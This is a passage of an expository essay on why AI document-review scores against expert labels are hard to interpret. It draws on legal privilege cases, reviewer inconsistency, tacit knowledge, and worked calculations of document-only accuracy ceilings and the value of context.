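# What expert reviewers know beyond the document, and what that means for evaluating AI

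## What a reviewer decides and what a document shows

In expert review, a professional reads a document and makes a decision about it that affects someone. A lawyer reviewing a company's email decides which messages the other side in a lawsuit will see. A radiologist decides whether a scan calls for a biopsy, and the maintainer of a software project decides whether to accept a stranger's code. AI systems, mostly large language models (programs that learn from very large collections of text and respond with text), now do some of this work, and researchers judge them by comparing their decisions with an expert's. This comparison is harder to interpret than it looks, because the expert often knows things about the case that aren't in the document.

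An invented email shows the difficulty. A lawyer finds it in the mailbox of a manufacturer that is defending a lawsuit. One manager sent it to another, and the whole text is:

> Dana says we should hold the shipment until this is sorted.

The lawyer has to decide whether the email is responsive, meaning that it falls within the other side's request, and whether it is privileged, meaning that the company may withhold it, usually because it is a confidential communication made to get or give legal advice. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) distinguish responsive documents, which the company must hand over on request unless privilege or a similar protection covers them, from relevant documents, which bear on the subject of the dispute.

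A reader can't judge even responsiveness from this document alone. "The shipment" might be the one in dispute or an unrelated load of packaging, and "this" could refer to anything. The lawyer probably knows what both refer to from working on the matter (a single case, deal or investigation handled for a client).

### Who Dana is, and what Dana was doing

Privilege depends on even more context. American courts protect confidential communications between lawyer and client made for the purpose of giving legal advice. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gives this definition in *In re Grand Jury* (2022). If Dana runs the warehouse, no lawyer is involved and the email is almost certainly not privileged. If Dana is the company's own lawyer and the goods might breach an export rule, the manager is passing on legal advice, and the email is a good candidate for protection.

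Dana's being a lawyer does not settle whether the message is privileged. The judges in *In re Grand Jury* observed that lawyers often "wear dual hats", as legal adviser and as trusted business adviser, and held that when a communication serves both purposes, a court must ask which was primary. If Dana wanted to hold the shipment because the customer pays late, that is business advice, and the same eleven words would not be protected. Presnell on Privileges' *Dual Purpose Emails to In House Counsel Are They Privileged* (2013) describes a Nevada case in which the court said that copying a lawyer on an email was also insufficient, and examined the purpose of each challenged email individually.

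Now suppose that Dana did give legal advice, and that somebody later forwarded the email outside the company. Forwarding can destroy a privilege that the email had when it was first sent. Presnell on Privileges' *Ninth Circuit Adopts Work-Product Waiver Standard* (2020) recounts how this happened to Sanmina, a company that took a $503 million tax deduction. Its in-house lawyers had written two memos that everyone agreed were privileged. Sanmina gave them to DLA Piper, a law firm, but the courts found that it had hired the firm to value some stock and not to advise on the law, so the memos lost their attorney-client privilege. A reviewer who knew that the recipient was a law firm, but not why Sanmina had hired it, would reasonably have thought the memos were still privileged.

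Not every disclosure has that effect. A guide by the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2025) explains that a client can share a communication with third parties whom the lawyer reasonably needs to give competent advice, and that the danger comes from sharing it with people who are not essential to that advice. So if an email was forwarded outside, the reviewer still has to find out who received it and why.

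Judges can disagree about how much weight to give evidence from outside a document. In *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered whether the county had to produce reports from a board that met after deaths and serious injuries in its custody. A lieutenant wrote the reports, and the sheriff's chief legal adviser sat on the board. The trial judge ruled that the reports were not privileged, read them in private, and still ordered the county to produce them. Two of the three appeal judges reversed that ruling. They found discussion of potential liability in every report, but they also relied heavily on outside evidence: a policy manual that gave the board's purpose as consulting legal counsel, sworn statements from two legal advisers, and a state auditor's criticism that the board cared mainly about lawsuits. The dissenting judge gave most weight to the reports, some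 of which record no lawyer as present or speaking.

The Ninth Circuit also set out the conditions for privilege in that opinion. Someone must seek legal advice from a professional legal adviser acting in that capacity. The communication must relate to that purpose, the client must make it in confidence, and the protection must not have been waived. A reader can't confirm any of these conditions from the Dana email alone. Neither manager is a lawyer, but that doesn't rule out privilege, since a lieutenant's reports qualified. Still, the case for privilege is much stronger for a formal report filed with counsel than for a passing remark between colleagues.

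Many documents are easier to judge than Dana's email. HWG's *Avoiding Privilege Pitfalls* (2023) describes a dispute over ten emails in which two were privileged on their face, because a subject line labelled the document as attorney work product and the sender wrote things like "you asked me for a summary of what I believe". The court refused to protect the other eight, although in-house counsel had taken part, because they seemed to concern only business. How much a reviewer loses by seeing the document alone therefore depends on how many documents in the pile resemble Dana's email and how many resemble those two, and those numbers have to be measured.

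### How a model gets its score

In most tests of AI on expert review, researchers give the model a document-only input, which is the file or text under review plus the instructions, and nothing else about the case. The model returns a decision, and the researchers compare it with a reference label, the decision they treat as correct, which an expert has usually supplied. A set of such labels is also called a "gold standard" or "ground truth".

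*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) worked this way with contracts. Senior lawyers set the ground truth, and the models matched or beat junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers at determining legal issues. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a contract and a question about it, and lawyers grade its written answer. The input is much narrower in *To Redact, or not to Redact* (Larooij and Graus, 2026), where a small model classified individual sentences by whether they fell under the privilege that protects a government's internal deliberations.

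The instructions can also supply a good deal of context. In *Beyond the Bar*, researchers prompted GPT-4 in a live legal matter with a review protocol, the written guidance that lawyers already produce for human reviewers. A protocol might well name the company's lawyers. If it lists Dana, the model has part of the answer before it reads any emails.

Researchers mostly report two measures, and both are simple fractions. With responsive documents as the example:

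- recall = responsive documents that the reviewer marked responsive ÷ all responsive documents
- precision = responsive documents that the reviewer marked responsive ÷ all documents that the reviewer marked responsive

Low recall means the reviewer missed things that matter, and low precision means the reviewer flagged too many that don't. Raising recall usually lowers precision, because a reviewer who flags more will find more of both.

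A recent comparison shows why both are necessary. The law firm Redgrave had 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry reviewed twice, once with a generative AI tool and once by a team of 24 people using older ranking software. To count as responsive, a document had to contain evidence bearing on legal compliance; mentioning opioids or drug promotion was not enough, the firm explains in an account carried by Conventus Law. A subject-matter expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. Measured against those labels, the AI tool had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, and the human team had 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, expected every vendor to be presenting these figures within the week.

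The AI tool flagged about 224 documents in the sample and was right about 64 of them, while the team flagged about 120 and was right about 47. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that match the expert's, was roughly 83% for the AI tool and 90% for the team. A reviewer who marked every document non-responsive without opening any would be 92.7% accurate.

Precision and recall fix that problem, but they still depend on the expert's judgment. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, make this one of their objections to the Redgrave result. They argue that the first-pass team, the person who wrote the AI tool's prompts and the expert each had a different idea of what "responsive" meant, so the scores may partly reflect whether the team's or the prompt writer's idea was closer to the expert's. They also object that people had the final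 say in one review and software in the other; once they corrected for this difference, the AI tool's advantage essentially vanished. Dependence on the expert is also a problem outside lawsuits. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, note that expert judgment commonly defines correctness in healthcare and law, and that a fixed set of such judgments adapts poorly once a model is used in a changing professional setting.

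### Three causes of disagreement

Suppose the expert marks the Dana email privileged and the model marks it not privileged. There are at least three quite different explanations.

The model may lack information. The expert knows that Dana is the company's lawyer and that "this" is a customs inquiry, but neither fact is available to the model. Any reader with the same information as the model, however able, would have to guess.

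The model may instead lack skill, and more facts about the case will not fix that. Even with the staff directory and an account of the customs inquiry, it would still label the document "not privileged", perhaps because it treats only documents written by lawyers as privileged.

The remaining possibility is reviewer noise, which is disagreement between reviewers, or between one reviewer's decisions at different times, that no difference in information explains. The expert may have been tired, or the email may be a borderline case that the expert judges differently from week to week. The reference label is then partly due to chance.

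Judgments can be noisy even when everyone has the information they need, and this noise is easy to underestimate. In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) showed 25 figures of the letter T to eleven people, about ten of them well-known lawyers and judges, and asked which were taller than they were wide, without letting them use rulers. Height and width differed by more than 5% in every figure, so each had a right answer. The eleven people gave nine different sets of answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

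Grossman and Cormack then looked at real review decisions from a 2009 research exercise built on mock lawsuits. Law students and contract lawyers had made the first pass, and senior lawyers had overturned 2,652 of their decisions on appeal. Grossman and Cormack re-read a sample of these using only the document, the request and the written guidelines. They judged that the senior lawyer was clearly right nearly 90% of the time and clearly wrong about 5% of the time, with only about 5% open to argument. One first-pass reviewer had apparently taken "rip it to shreds" for a reference to destroying documents.

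This is decent evidence that much disagreement is ordinary error, which a careful second reading can catch. It is weaker evidence about missing information, because mock lawsuits have no client, no history and no one like Dana, and because the senior lawyers had already written their understanding of each request into the guidelines. It also doesn't separate lack of skill from occasional slips. If a reviewer misreads "rip it to shreds", that single decision doesn't show whether they slipped once or lack the ability to read such figures of speech.

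Experts are inconsistent too. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one of the requests, and she judged ten of her own contested calls again without seeing her earlier answers. She stood by five, reversed three and called two arguable. Those ten were the hardest cases, so the 50% figure does not estimate her usual consistency. Cormack and Grossman give broader figures for overlap, which is the number of documents that both of two readings mark responsive divided by the number that at least one does. In the Redgrave data, the overlap between the expert and the first-pass team was 0.32. In earlier work, where one state archivist judged the same records at two different times, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. Since the archivist could not fully reproduce earlier decisions, requiring a model to reproduce all of them is a poor standard.

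A single accuracy figure adds all of this together. Suppose a model's decisions match an expert's on 800 emails out of 1,000. The other 200 could all be Dana emails, in which case a staff directory might fix most of them. They could be emails where the model wrongly judges how forwarding affects privilege, in which case the directory wouldn't help and the model needs better training. Or they could be borderline emails that the expert would have decided differently a month later, which leaves little in the model to fix. Accuracy is 80% in each case, and real cases will mix all three.

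One cause can also make another hard to detect. When the deciding fact is missing from the email, a model that understands privilege law well may score the same as one that barely understands it, because both are guessing. A researcher who tested models only on such emails would conclude that skill makes no difference. Agreement with the expert can also be misleading. Most people whom managers mention in emails are not lawyers, so a model that always answers "not privileged" to messages like this one will often match the expert without understanding privilege at all.

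### What the model brings with it

"Document-only" describes what the researchers give the model, which also has a great deal of general and professional knowledge from training. A current model can explain the primary-purpose test and suggest reasons why a company might hold a shipment, from unpaid invoices to export controls. It can also recognize that the answer depends on who Dana is. A newly hired lawyer on the first morning of the case would be in much the same position, with a good education but no knowledge of the people involved.

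The model usually lacks knowledge of this case, such as who Dana is, what the two managers were worried about, and where the email went afterwards. Famous cases are the exception. Cormack and Grossman caution that the opioid litigation has had so much press and commentary that results from it may not carry over to matters nobody has written about. They do not explain why, but one plausible explanation is that a model's training data covered the companies, the drugs and the accusations before it was given any documents to review. Public archives are convenient for researchers, but a model that does well on one may do worse on the files of a manufacturer that has never been in the news.

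## Kinds of knowledge that lie outside the document

The lawyer who reads the Dana email brings four kinds of knowledge that are not in it: facts about the case, such as Dana's job; conventions of the company or the legal team; an understanding of the review's purpose and the consequences of a mistake; and a learned ability to spot emails that need a second look. A researcher who wanted to give this knowledge to a model would need a different method for each kind. We can sort the four kinds reasonably well by asking whether handing over a file would supply what is missing.

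### Facts of the case

Many of the missing facts are written down elsewhere. Dana's job title is in the staff directory, and the customs inquiry probably has its own folder. A reader with both can work out most of what the email means.

Some facts are unrecorded, meaning that no existing file contains them. Suppose the manager phoned Dana that morning to ask whether the shipment was legal, and Dana answered on the same call. The call makes the email a report of legal advice, but nobody made a note of it. Either Dana or the manager could write it down in one sentence if asked.

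Scientists have a similar advantage when they read about their own work. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to judge a model's answers to questions about papers they had written. One question was how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The model described a test in which 8 of 185 microphones needed replacing. An expert called this accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main early test, and also marked an error in the order of events. The model's developer noticed that something important was missing but did not notice the error in the order. With a dated list of the tests, the developer would probably have caught it too.

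The classic account of this kind of knowledge is an economics paper, Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). It argues against central planning on the grounds that no planner could gather all the facts needed for good decisions. Hayek contrasted scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His everyday examples include a machine that stands idle part of the time, surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, and a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers.

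None of this is hard to put into words. The shipper could tell anyone which steamers have room. But Hayek argued that such facts are scattered among many people and keep changing, and that a central office that receives them as statistics loses the differences in location and quality that matter for a particular decision. He wanted to leave those decisions to the "man on the spot". A lawyer six months into a matter similarly knows hundreds of facts. Any one email needs two or three of them, and the lawyer can't tell in advance which ones to write down.

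Hayek also recognized that the "man on the spot" needs information from elsewhere, and he thought prices conveyed it in condensed form. A manufacturer that uses tin needs to know that tin has become scarcer, but not why. Document review has no mechanism as simple as prices, and the closest equivalent is the review protocol, which someone has to write and keep up to date.

### Conventions of an office, client or project

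Every workplace has habits that change what its documents mean. At this manufacturer, warehouse staff might use "hold" for goods awaiting a quality check, which would make the email routine. Managers might write "Dana says" about anything from the legal department, even if someone else there wrote it. The reviewing lawyers have their own habits, and may have agreed to send every second-hand report of legal advice to one senior colleague.

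A file helps if someone has written the convention down, but often nobody has, because the people who follow it don't think of it as a convention. The sociologist Harry Collins found an example in the early 1970s while studying physicists who were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA-laser (retold in Collins and Thorne, 2026, *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*). The laser needed a capacitor about the size of a car battery. People working from the circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench, and their lasers didn't work. People who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down in a metal frame, just above the top electrode, as that group did. This kept the connecting lead short, and a long lead has too much inductance (opposition to sudden changes in current) for the laser to fire.

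Builders could copy the arrangement without knowing anything about inductance. The circuit diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show wire length. Once physicists understood and described the reason, a sentence in the instructions would have been enough.

### What the review is for

The same email can call for different decisions in different reviews. If the lawyer is preparing documents for the other side, the main danger is disclosing legal advice. If the company has hired the lawyer to find out whether its managers broke export rules, the email is evidence that somebody raised a concern, and it should get high priority whether or not it is privileged. The decision also depends on whether anyone will check the reviewer's work. A reviewer can flag doubtful emails if a senior colleague will check them, but otherwise has to decide on them alone.

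The right way to fight a fire also depends on the purpose. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed fire commanders about difficult incidents. In one house fire, the commander sent a crew inside with a hose. Spraying water through the back windows might have been faster, but it would have driven the fire further into the house. The commander said that the back might be the right choice if nobody was inside, if the house wasn't worth saving, or if fighting the fire from within would endanger the buildings next door. A stranger therefore couldn't tell from a photograph of the fire which approach was correct.

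A written brief can usually supply the purpose and the stakes, often in a paragraph. But its writer leaves out whatever seems obvious, and each reader fills the gap differently. Cormack and Grossman saw this problem with the word "responsive" in the Redgrave comparison.

### Skill that experts can't fully explain

Suppose an experienced lawyer pauses at the Dana email before knowing who Dana is. In it, the manager passes on an instruction that will upset a customer and gives no reason except "this". In the lawyer's experience, people write that way when counsel has told them to keep details out of email. If a colleague asked why the lawyer had paused, the lawyer might only be able to say that the message looked odd. A new reviewer could read the entire case file and still not have that reaction.

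One kind is tacit knowledge. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

Klein and his co-authors give the best-known account of how this works in a profession. They interviewed 26 commanders, who had 23 years of experience on average, and identified 156 moments at which a commander could have chosen differently. In over 80% of cases, the commander recognized the situation as typical and knew at once what to do. Fewer than 12% showed any sign of comparing options side by side, though the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices between options. They called this process recognition-primed decision making. According to ShadowBox Training's *A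 Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), a person who recognizes a pattern knows which cues matter, which goals are plausible, what should happen next, and what people typically do. If what happens next isn't what the person expected, they look at the situation again.

One officer's story shows that last step. The crew was spraying what seemed to be the source of a fire at the back of a house, but the water wasn't having its usual effect, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. The officer had no idea what was going on but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought the mismatch was the cue, because heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together and here they did not.

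The researchers could put into words something that the officer could not, but their explanation would still not turn a beginner into a commander. They point out that "If the firefighters are in danger, remove them" is a sensible rule but useless to anyone who can't tell when firefighters are in danger. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have the same problem with NEC (necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease). Militello (1995) explains in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* that any of several small changes may be an early sign of NEC, but most infants show all of them at some point during their stay. Experienced nurses keep track of these changes and notice when they cluster. The teaching literature did little to help new nurses learn to do this.

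The figures from the fire study are rough because commanders described events from memory, and interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives before a moment would count as a decision. The study also wasn't designed to test whether recognition leads to good decisions. Kahneman and Klein later worked out the conditions under which such intuition deserves trust. One commander, rescuing a woman who was hanging from a highway sign, considered four options in under a minute. The woman slipped out of the belt he chose and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realized only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better.

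### How much of this is only unrecorded

People often call knowledge tacit when nobody has tried to write it down. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three things that go by the name:

- Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realize what the other person needs to hear.
- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on people's bodies and brains, as in balancing on a bicycle. Scientists could describe it in principle, even if the rider can't.
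- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group or society, and people pick it up by living in it. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for instance, but what counts as an acceptable loaf is up to the people who eat bread. Collins thinks nobody can make this kind explicit, as far as anyone can foresee.

Collins says people confuse the three because they look the same to the learner, who has to spend time with someone who knows. They also usually occur together. But much of what the TEA-laser builders lacked was relational, and so is most of what a stranger lacks when reading the Dana email. Someone could explain the phone call, the warehouse's use of "hold" and the purpose of the review in a minute. The email is hard to judge because the reader has no access to this information, which is much easier to fix than a missing skill.

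Much of even Collins's own example of collective knowledge is easy to look up. He sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one respondent called it "professionally done", but they recognized it as fringe science and chose not to study it further. Collins and Thorne list eight reasons and treat nearly all of them as tacit. Four are that the physicists had never heard of the journal, had never heard of the author, had never come across similar work by the author, and saw little record of accomplishment. A librarian could mostly work these out from a citation index. The fifth is that the journal's authors mainly cite each other. A program could count those citations, although, as Collins and Thorne say, nobody knows where to set the limit. The other three are harder to look up: the style of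 the paper, the feeling that the time for attacks on relativity has passed, and the habits of attention that physicists acquire in training.

Economists who study lending describe a similar mixture as hard and soft information. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, describe hard information as mostly numerical, easy to send, and equally meaningful to someone who didn't collect it. A record of bills paid on time is hard information, while a loan officer's opinion that the borrower is honest is soft, because it depends on who formed it and how. Scoring honesty from one to five doesn't make the opinion hard unless everyone means the same thing by a three. The officer also often can't tell which observations will matter until a decision comes up, and so has no sensible way to file them.

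Liberti and Petersen credit Stein (2002) with explaining why this affects how banks are organized. In a small bank with few layers of management, the person who knows the borrower can also make the decision. A large bank that makes decisions at head office needs information that keeps its meaning when it is sent there.

Soft information can be partly converted into hard information, though. In the nineteenth century, American merchants began selling to distant customers they had never met. Credit agencies collected facts and rumors from local merchants, lawyers and bankers, and reduced them to two scores, one for wealth and one for ability and willingness to repay. A merchant could then lend to a stranger based on these scores. A report could convey part of the personal knowledge that had seemed essential to this business, though some detail was lost.

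Overlooking soft information can be expensive. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, by Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David, examines an experiment in which a bank paid some loan officers by the volume of loans they made. These officers gave more weight to hard information. Defaults on their loans rose by 24%, although the approved loans looked no different in observable characteristics, and Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers were overlooking unfavorable soft information. The loans were also 15% larger, which might account for some of the rise. The result also doesn't separate information the officers could have noted in the file, such as a rumor about a lost customer, from impressions they couldn't have put into words, a difference that matters a great deal to a bank that wants to automate the decision.

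### Whether a model can learn what nobody wrote down

Better files would fix much of the problem, but they wouldn't supply the lawyer's sense that an email looks odd. Collins and Thorne argue that language models can't now acquire some of this knowledge. Their argument is about science, but it carries over to other professions, and it has four premises:

1. Experts rely on collective tacit knowledge to decide what to take seriously.
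2. They acquire it by belonging to a group, mostly through conversation among people who trust one another.
3. Language models learn mainly from written text, and they have no access to those conversations.
4. Writing catches up only as the group settles a question, and by then new unwritten knowledge has appeared.

If all four are true, a model should do well on settled questions and poorly on questions still in dispute. In 2025, Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every one answered no. Collins and Thorne attribute this to a written record that had become unambiguous, and perhaps to corrections by the developers, rather than to the models' judgment.

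The fringe-physics case supports the claim that experts use such knowledge. It only weakly supports the claim that conversation is the only way to get it, because Collins did not test whether a well-read outsider would have spotted the same paper. Collins and Thorne allow that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources, though they doubt that physicists would be comfortable relying on them. They also accept that a model could one day listen in on an expert community, as Collins did with gravitational-wave physicists for 45 years. But they say it would still lack the general training in physics that comes first, and they consider unrestricted learning from speech dangerous. Models therefore lack access to conversation because of how people use them today, which could change.

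The main reply is that experts don't have to state their knowledge for a model to learn it. Polanyi's remark is about what experts can tell, but models can also learn from what experts do. A lawyer who can't explain why an email looked odd can still mark it for a second look. Ten thousand such decisions may contain a pattern that a model can learn, even if no lawyer could describe it.

This also makes the dispute over why tacit knowledge is tacit less important. There may be too much of it to write down, in which case better recording and more computing power would eventually help. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues instead that it is impossible to write down. Either way, the difficulty is in writing rules, which a model that learns from examples doesn't need. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) gives the reply philosophical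 support by arguing that models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, although Davies denied that neural networks could. But his definition concerns how knowledge is organized inside a system, so meeting it wouldn't make a model good at reviewing email.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tests the reply directly in mathematics tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a child's mistake and had turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's response and an expert's, and asked it to write out how the experts think. They then had GPT-4o respond to new mistakes using one guide or the other. Responses written with the guide drawn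 from examples scored 0.246 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did no better than the experts' own, so the examples seem to have made the difference.

The guide drawn from examples also helped people. Cho and colleagues recruited novices online, gave each of them one of the guides, and compared their answers with an expert's. Novices' answers were 0.517 points closer to the expert's with this guide than with the experts' guide. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had earlier found that an AI assistant helped new customer-support agents work more like experienced ones.

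The tutoring result is real but narrower than the paper's title suggests. Most of the gain was in how caring the answers seemed, and among the novices there was no significant difference in usefulness. The better guide told tutors to acknowledge the student's effort and end with encouragement. Experts can put that advice into words, and their own guide listed encouragement among many options. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and it rated the experts' real answers only about 0.04 points above those it wrote without a guide. Because this measure barely separates expert tutors from an unaided model, it is weak evidence of whether a guide has captured the tutors' expertise.

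The reply applies best to somatic knowledge, one of Collins's three kinds. This knowledge has a stable pattern that scientists could in principle describe, and it is hard to express mainly because of the limits of human brains and bodies. The quick recognition that Klein and colleagues studied seems largely somatic, and a model could plausibly learn it from enough labelled cases if those cases included the cues. For example, a model would learn little from a fire commander's decisions if nobody had recorded how hot and quiet the fire was.

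The reply applies to relational knowledge only where there is a pattern to find. A model that has seen a few hundred of the team's past decisions could infer that the team sends second-hand legal advice to a senior colleague. It couldn't infer this morning's phone call with Dana, a single event that happened after those decisions, so someone has to tell it about the call.

The disagreement is about collective knowledge. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that Collins's evidence shows only people interacting, not knowledge that belongs to the group itself. If that is right, a model with a full enough record of the interactions would face no special barrier to learning it. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) grants that models could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. That would help with physics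 or privilege law, where people publish a great deal. It would help much less with twelve lawyers on one case, who may have changed their minds last week about which documents count as responsive and not yet marked any under the new understanding.

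## How much missing context can cost, and how to detect it

Even a model that has learned privilege law perfectly will get some emails wrong without information about calls like this morning's with Dana. A short calculation gives the minimum number of errors to expect from any reader who sees only the text.

### The document-only ceiling

Call the document D, the context C and the right label Y. Context is any information outside the document that bears on the decision, so Y can depend on both D and C. A reader who has only D can do no better than choose the label that is most likely given D. If 40% of emails that read like Dana's are privileged, the best choice is "not privileged", which will be right 60% of the time. The document-only ceiling is the average of that best chance over every document in the pile:

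> document-only ceiling = E[ max over y of P(Y = y | D) ]

P(Y = y | D) is the probability that y is the right label for a document with text D, "max over y" takes the largest of those probabilities, and E averages over documents. No method that labels from the text alone can beat this figure except by luck. Such a method has to choose a label for each text, and the chance that its choice is right can't exceed the largest of the probabilities for that text. Since this limit holds for each document, it also holds for the average.

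A reader who has both the document D and the context C can reach an accuracy of E[ max over y of P(Y = y | D, C) ]. This is never lower than the best accuracy from the document alone, since the reader could ignore C. The difference is the accuracy that an otherwise perfect reader loses by not having the context.

### An invented pile of 1,000 emails

Imagine 1,000 emails, of which 320 are privileged. The text is enough to classify 700 of them, 200 as privileged and 500 as not privileged. The other 300 read like Dana's. Of these, 120 are privileged and 180 are not, and nothing in the text helps distinguish them.

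The most accurate rule labels the 700 unambiguous emails correctly and marks all 300 ambiguous ones "not privileged". That makes 880 correct decisions, so the maximum accuracy is 88%. But the rule finds only 200 of the 320 privileged emails, a recall of 62.5%, and the company would hand the remaining 120 to the other side.

Suppose a model scores 86% and a reviewer with the case file scores 95%. If the best possible score without the file is 88%, better legal reasoning could gain the model at most two of the nine points between it and the reviewer. The other seven require the case file. A buyer who saw only the 86% and the 95% might well conclude that the model doesn't understand privilege.

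In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) similarly divide a model's expected loss into its excess loss over the best prediction possible from its input, the loss that a full specification of the input would remove, and the loss that would remain even then. If 95% is the best anyone could do with the case file, the model's 14% error rate divides into 2, 7 and 5 points. These match missing skill, missing information and noise fairly well, though some of the last five points may come from the reviewer's own lack of skill.

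Their framework also suggests a way to spot documents that need context, which is to measure how much a model's answer changes across several plausible meanings of an unclear question such as "Who won the race?" Vashurin and colleagues tested this with a small model, Gemma E2B, on 1,000 intact questions and 1,000 they had damaged. The method ranked a damaged question above an intact one 78% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model's overall uncertainty did nearly as well, at 74%. On a separate set of naturally ambiguous questions, the method scored 66% and overall uncertainty 52%. A model could check the Dana email in the same way, by answering once as if Dana were a lawyer and once as if Dana ran the warehouse. This only works for interpretations the model can generate, so it may miss a phone call that the text doesn't hint at.

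### Estimating the ceiling from real labels

The 88% figure depends on the 300 emails looking alike to every reader. Suppose a careful reader notices that 100 of them use slightly more formal wording, and that 70 of those are privileged, compared with 50 of the other 200. The best rule now flags the 100 but not the other 200, getting 70 right in the first group and 150 in the second, which raises accuracy to 92%. The first estimate was too low because whoever made it had grouped together emails with different wording.

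In real piles, the probabilities are unknown and difficult to estimate. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the corresponding minimum error rate, which is one minus the largest label probability, averaged over texts. The task was to label the emotion in short texts, and only about three people had labelled each one. With seven emotion categories, different standard estimators put the minimum error rate between 26% and 39%. Across all the estimates, the estimated share of one classifier's errors that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. Given this uncertainty, Inoshita claims only that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

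The floor also depends on the labellers, the guidelines, the amount of context and the list of labels. When a model does better than its supposed limit, Inoshita treats this as a warning that the estimate may be wrong, the test answers may have leaked, or the model and the limit may have been scored by different rules. In document review, the model may also have learned some of the context in training, if the case was in the news.

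Disagreement between labellers is a poor measure of missing context if none of them has it. Ten lawyers who see only the Dana email might all mark it "not privileged". Their agreement would suggest a ceiling near 100% for such emails, but the true figure in the example is 60%. To measure what the text leaves out, researchers need labels from people who have read the case file.

### What the missing context is worth

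Accuracy weights a missed privileged email and a false flag equally. Suppose a miss does 10 units of harm, because the other side reads the company's legal advice, and a false flag does 1, because a colleague has to take a second look. Leaving the 300 ambiguous emails unflagged then does 1,200 units of harm, and flagging them all does 180. The best rule based on the text alone is therefore to flag all 300. Its accuracy is only 82%, six points below the ceiling, but it finds all 320 privileged emails.

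A case file that settled every ambiguous email would prevent those 180 units of loss. If both kinds of error carried a loss of 1, the same file would prevent 120 units with the same emails. Decision theorists call this reduction in loss the value of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally. People often misread a signal or give it the wrong weight, so the value they get can be lower. Field evidence on overrides is relevant to how much lower.

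Context that only shifts the odds may be worth nothing. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a needless flag, a reviewer should flag an email whenever the chance that it is privileged exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. (At a chance p, the average loss is 10p from not flagging and 1 − p from flagging, and the two are equal at p = 1/11.) Suppose a list of the legal department's projects lowers the chance from 0.4 to 0.2 for 180 of the ambiguous emails and raises it to 0.7 for the other 120. Both figures are still above 1/11, so the reviewer flags all 300, just as they would without the list.

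A staff directory might do the opposite. Suppose it shows that 100 of the emails mention nobody from the legal department, and that only 2 of those are privileged. Now the reviewer can stop flagging the 100. The savings, in units, are:

| Context | Both errors cost 1 | A miss costs 10, a false flag 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete case file | 120 | 180 |
| List of legal projects | 48 | 0 |
| Staff directory | 36 | 78 |

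A team that can get only one of the two partial sources can't use an accuracy score to decide between them. It should choose the project list if both kinds of error are equally bad, and the directory if misses are much worse.

### Information that changes no decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) apply this reasoning to human review of AI in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. They argue that a hospital considering having radiologists check a model's readings should ask whether the radiologists know something that would change what the hospital does, not just something the model doesn't know.

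They measure this with a quantity called boundary regret. Start with the model's probabilities, and the action that is best given them. A radiologist then gives an opinion, and the probabilities change. Boundary regret is the expected reward of the best action under the new probabilities, minus the expected reward of sticking with the old action. If the old action is still the best, the regret is zero. Write V for the expected reward of the best action available. Then:

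> value of consulting the human = E[ V(new probabilities) ] − V(old probabilities) = E[ boundary regret ]

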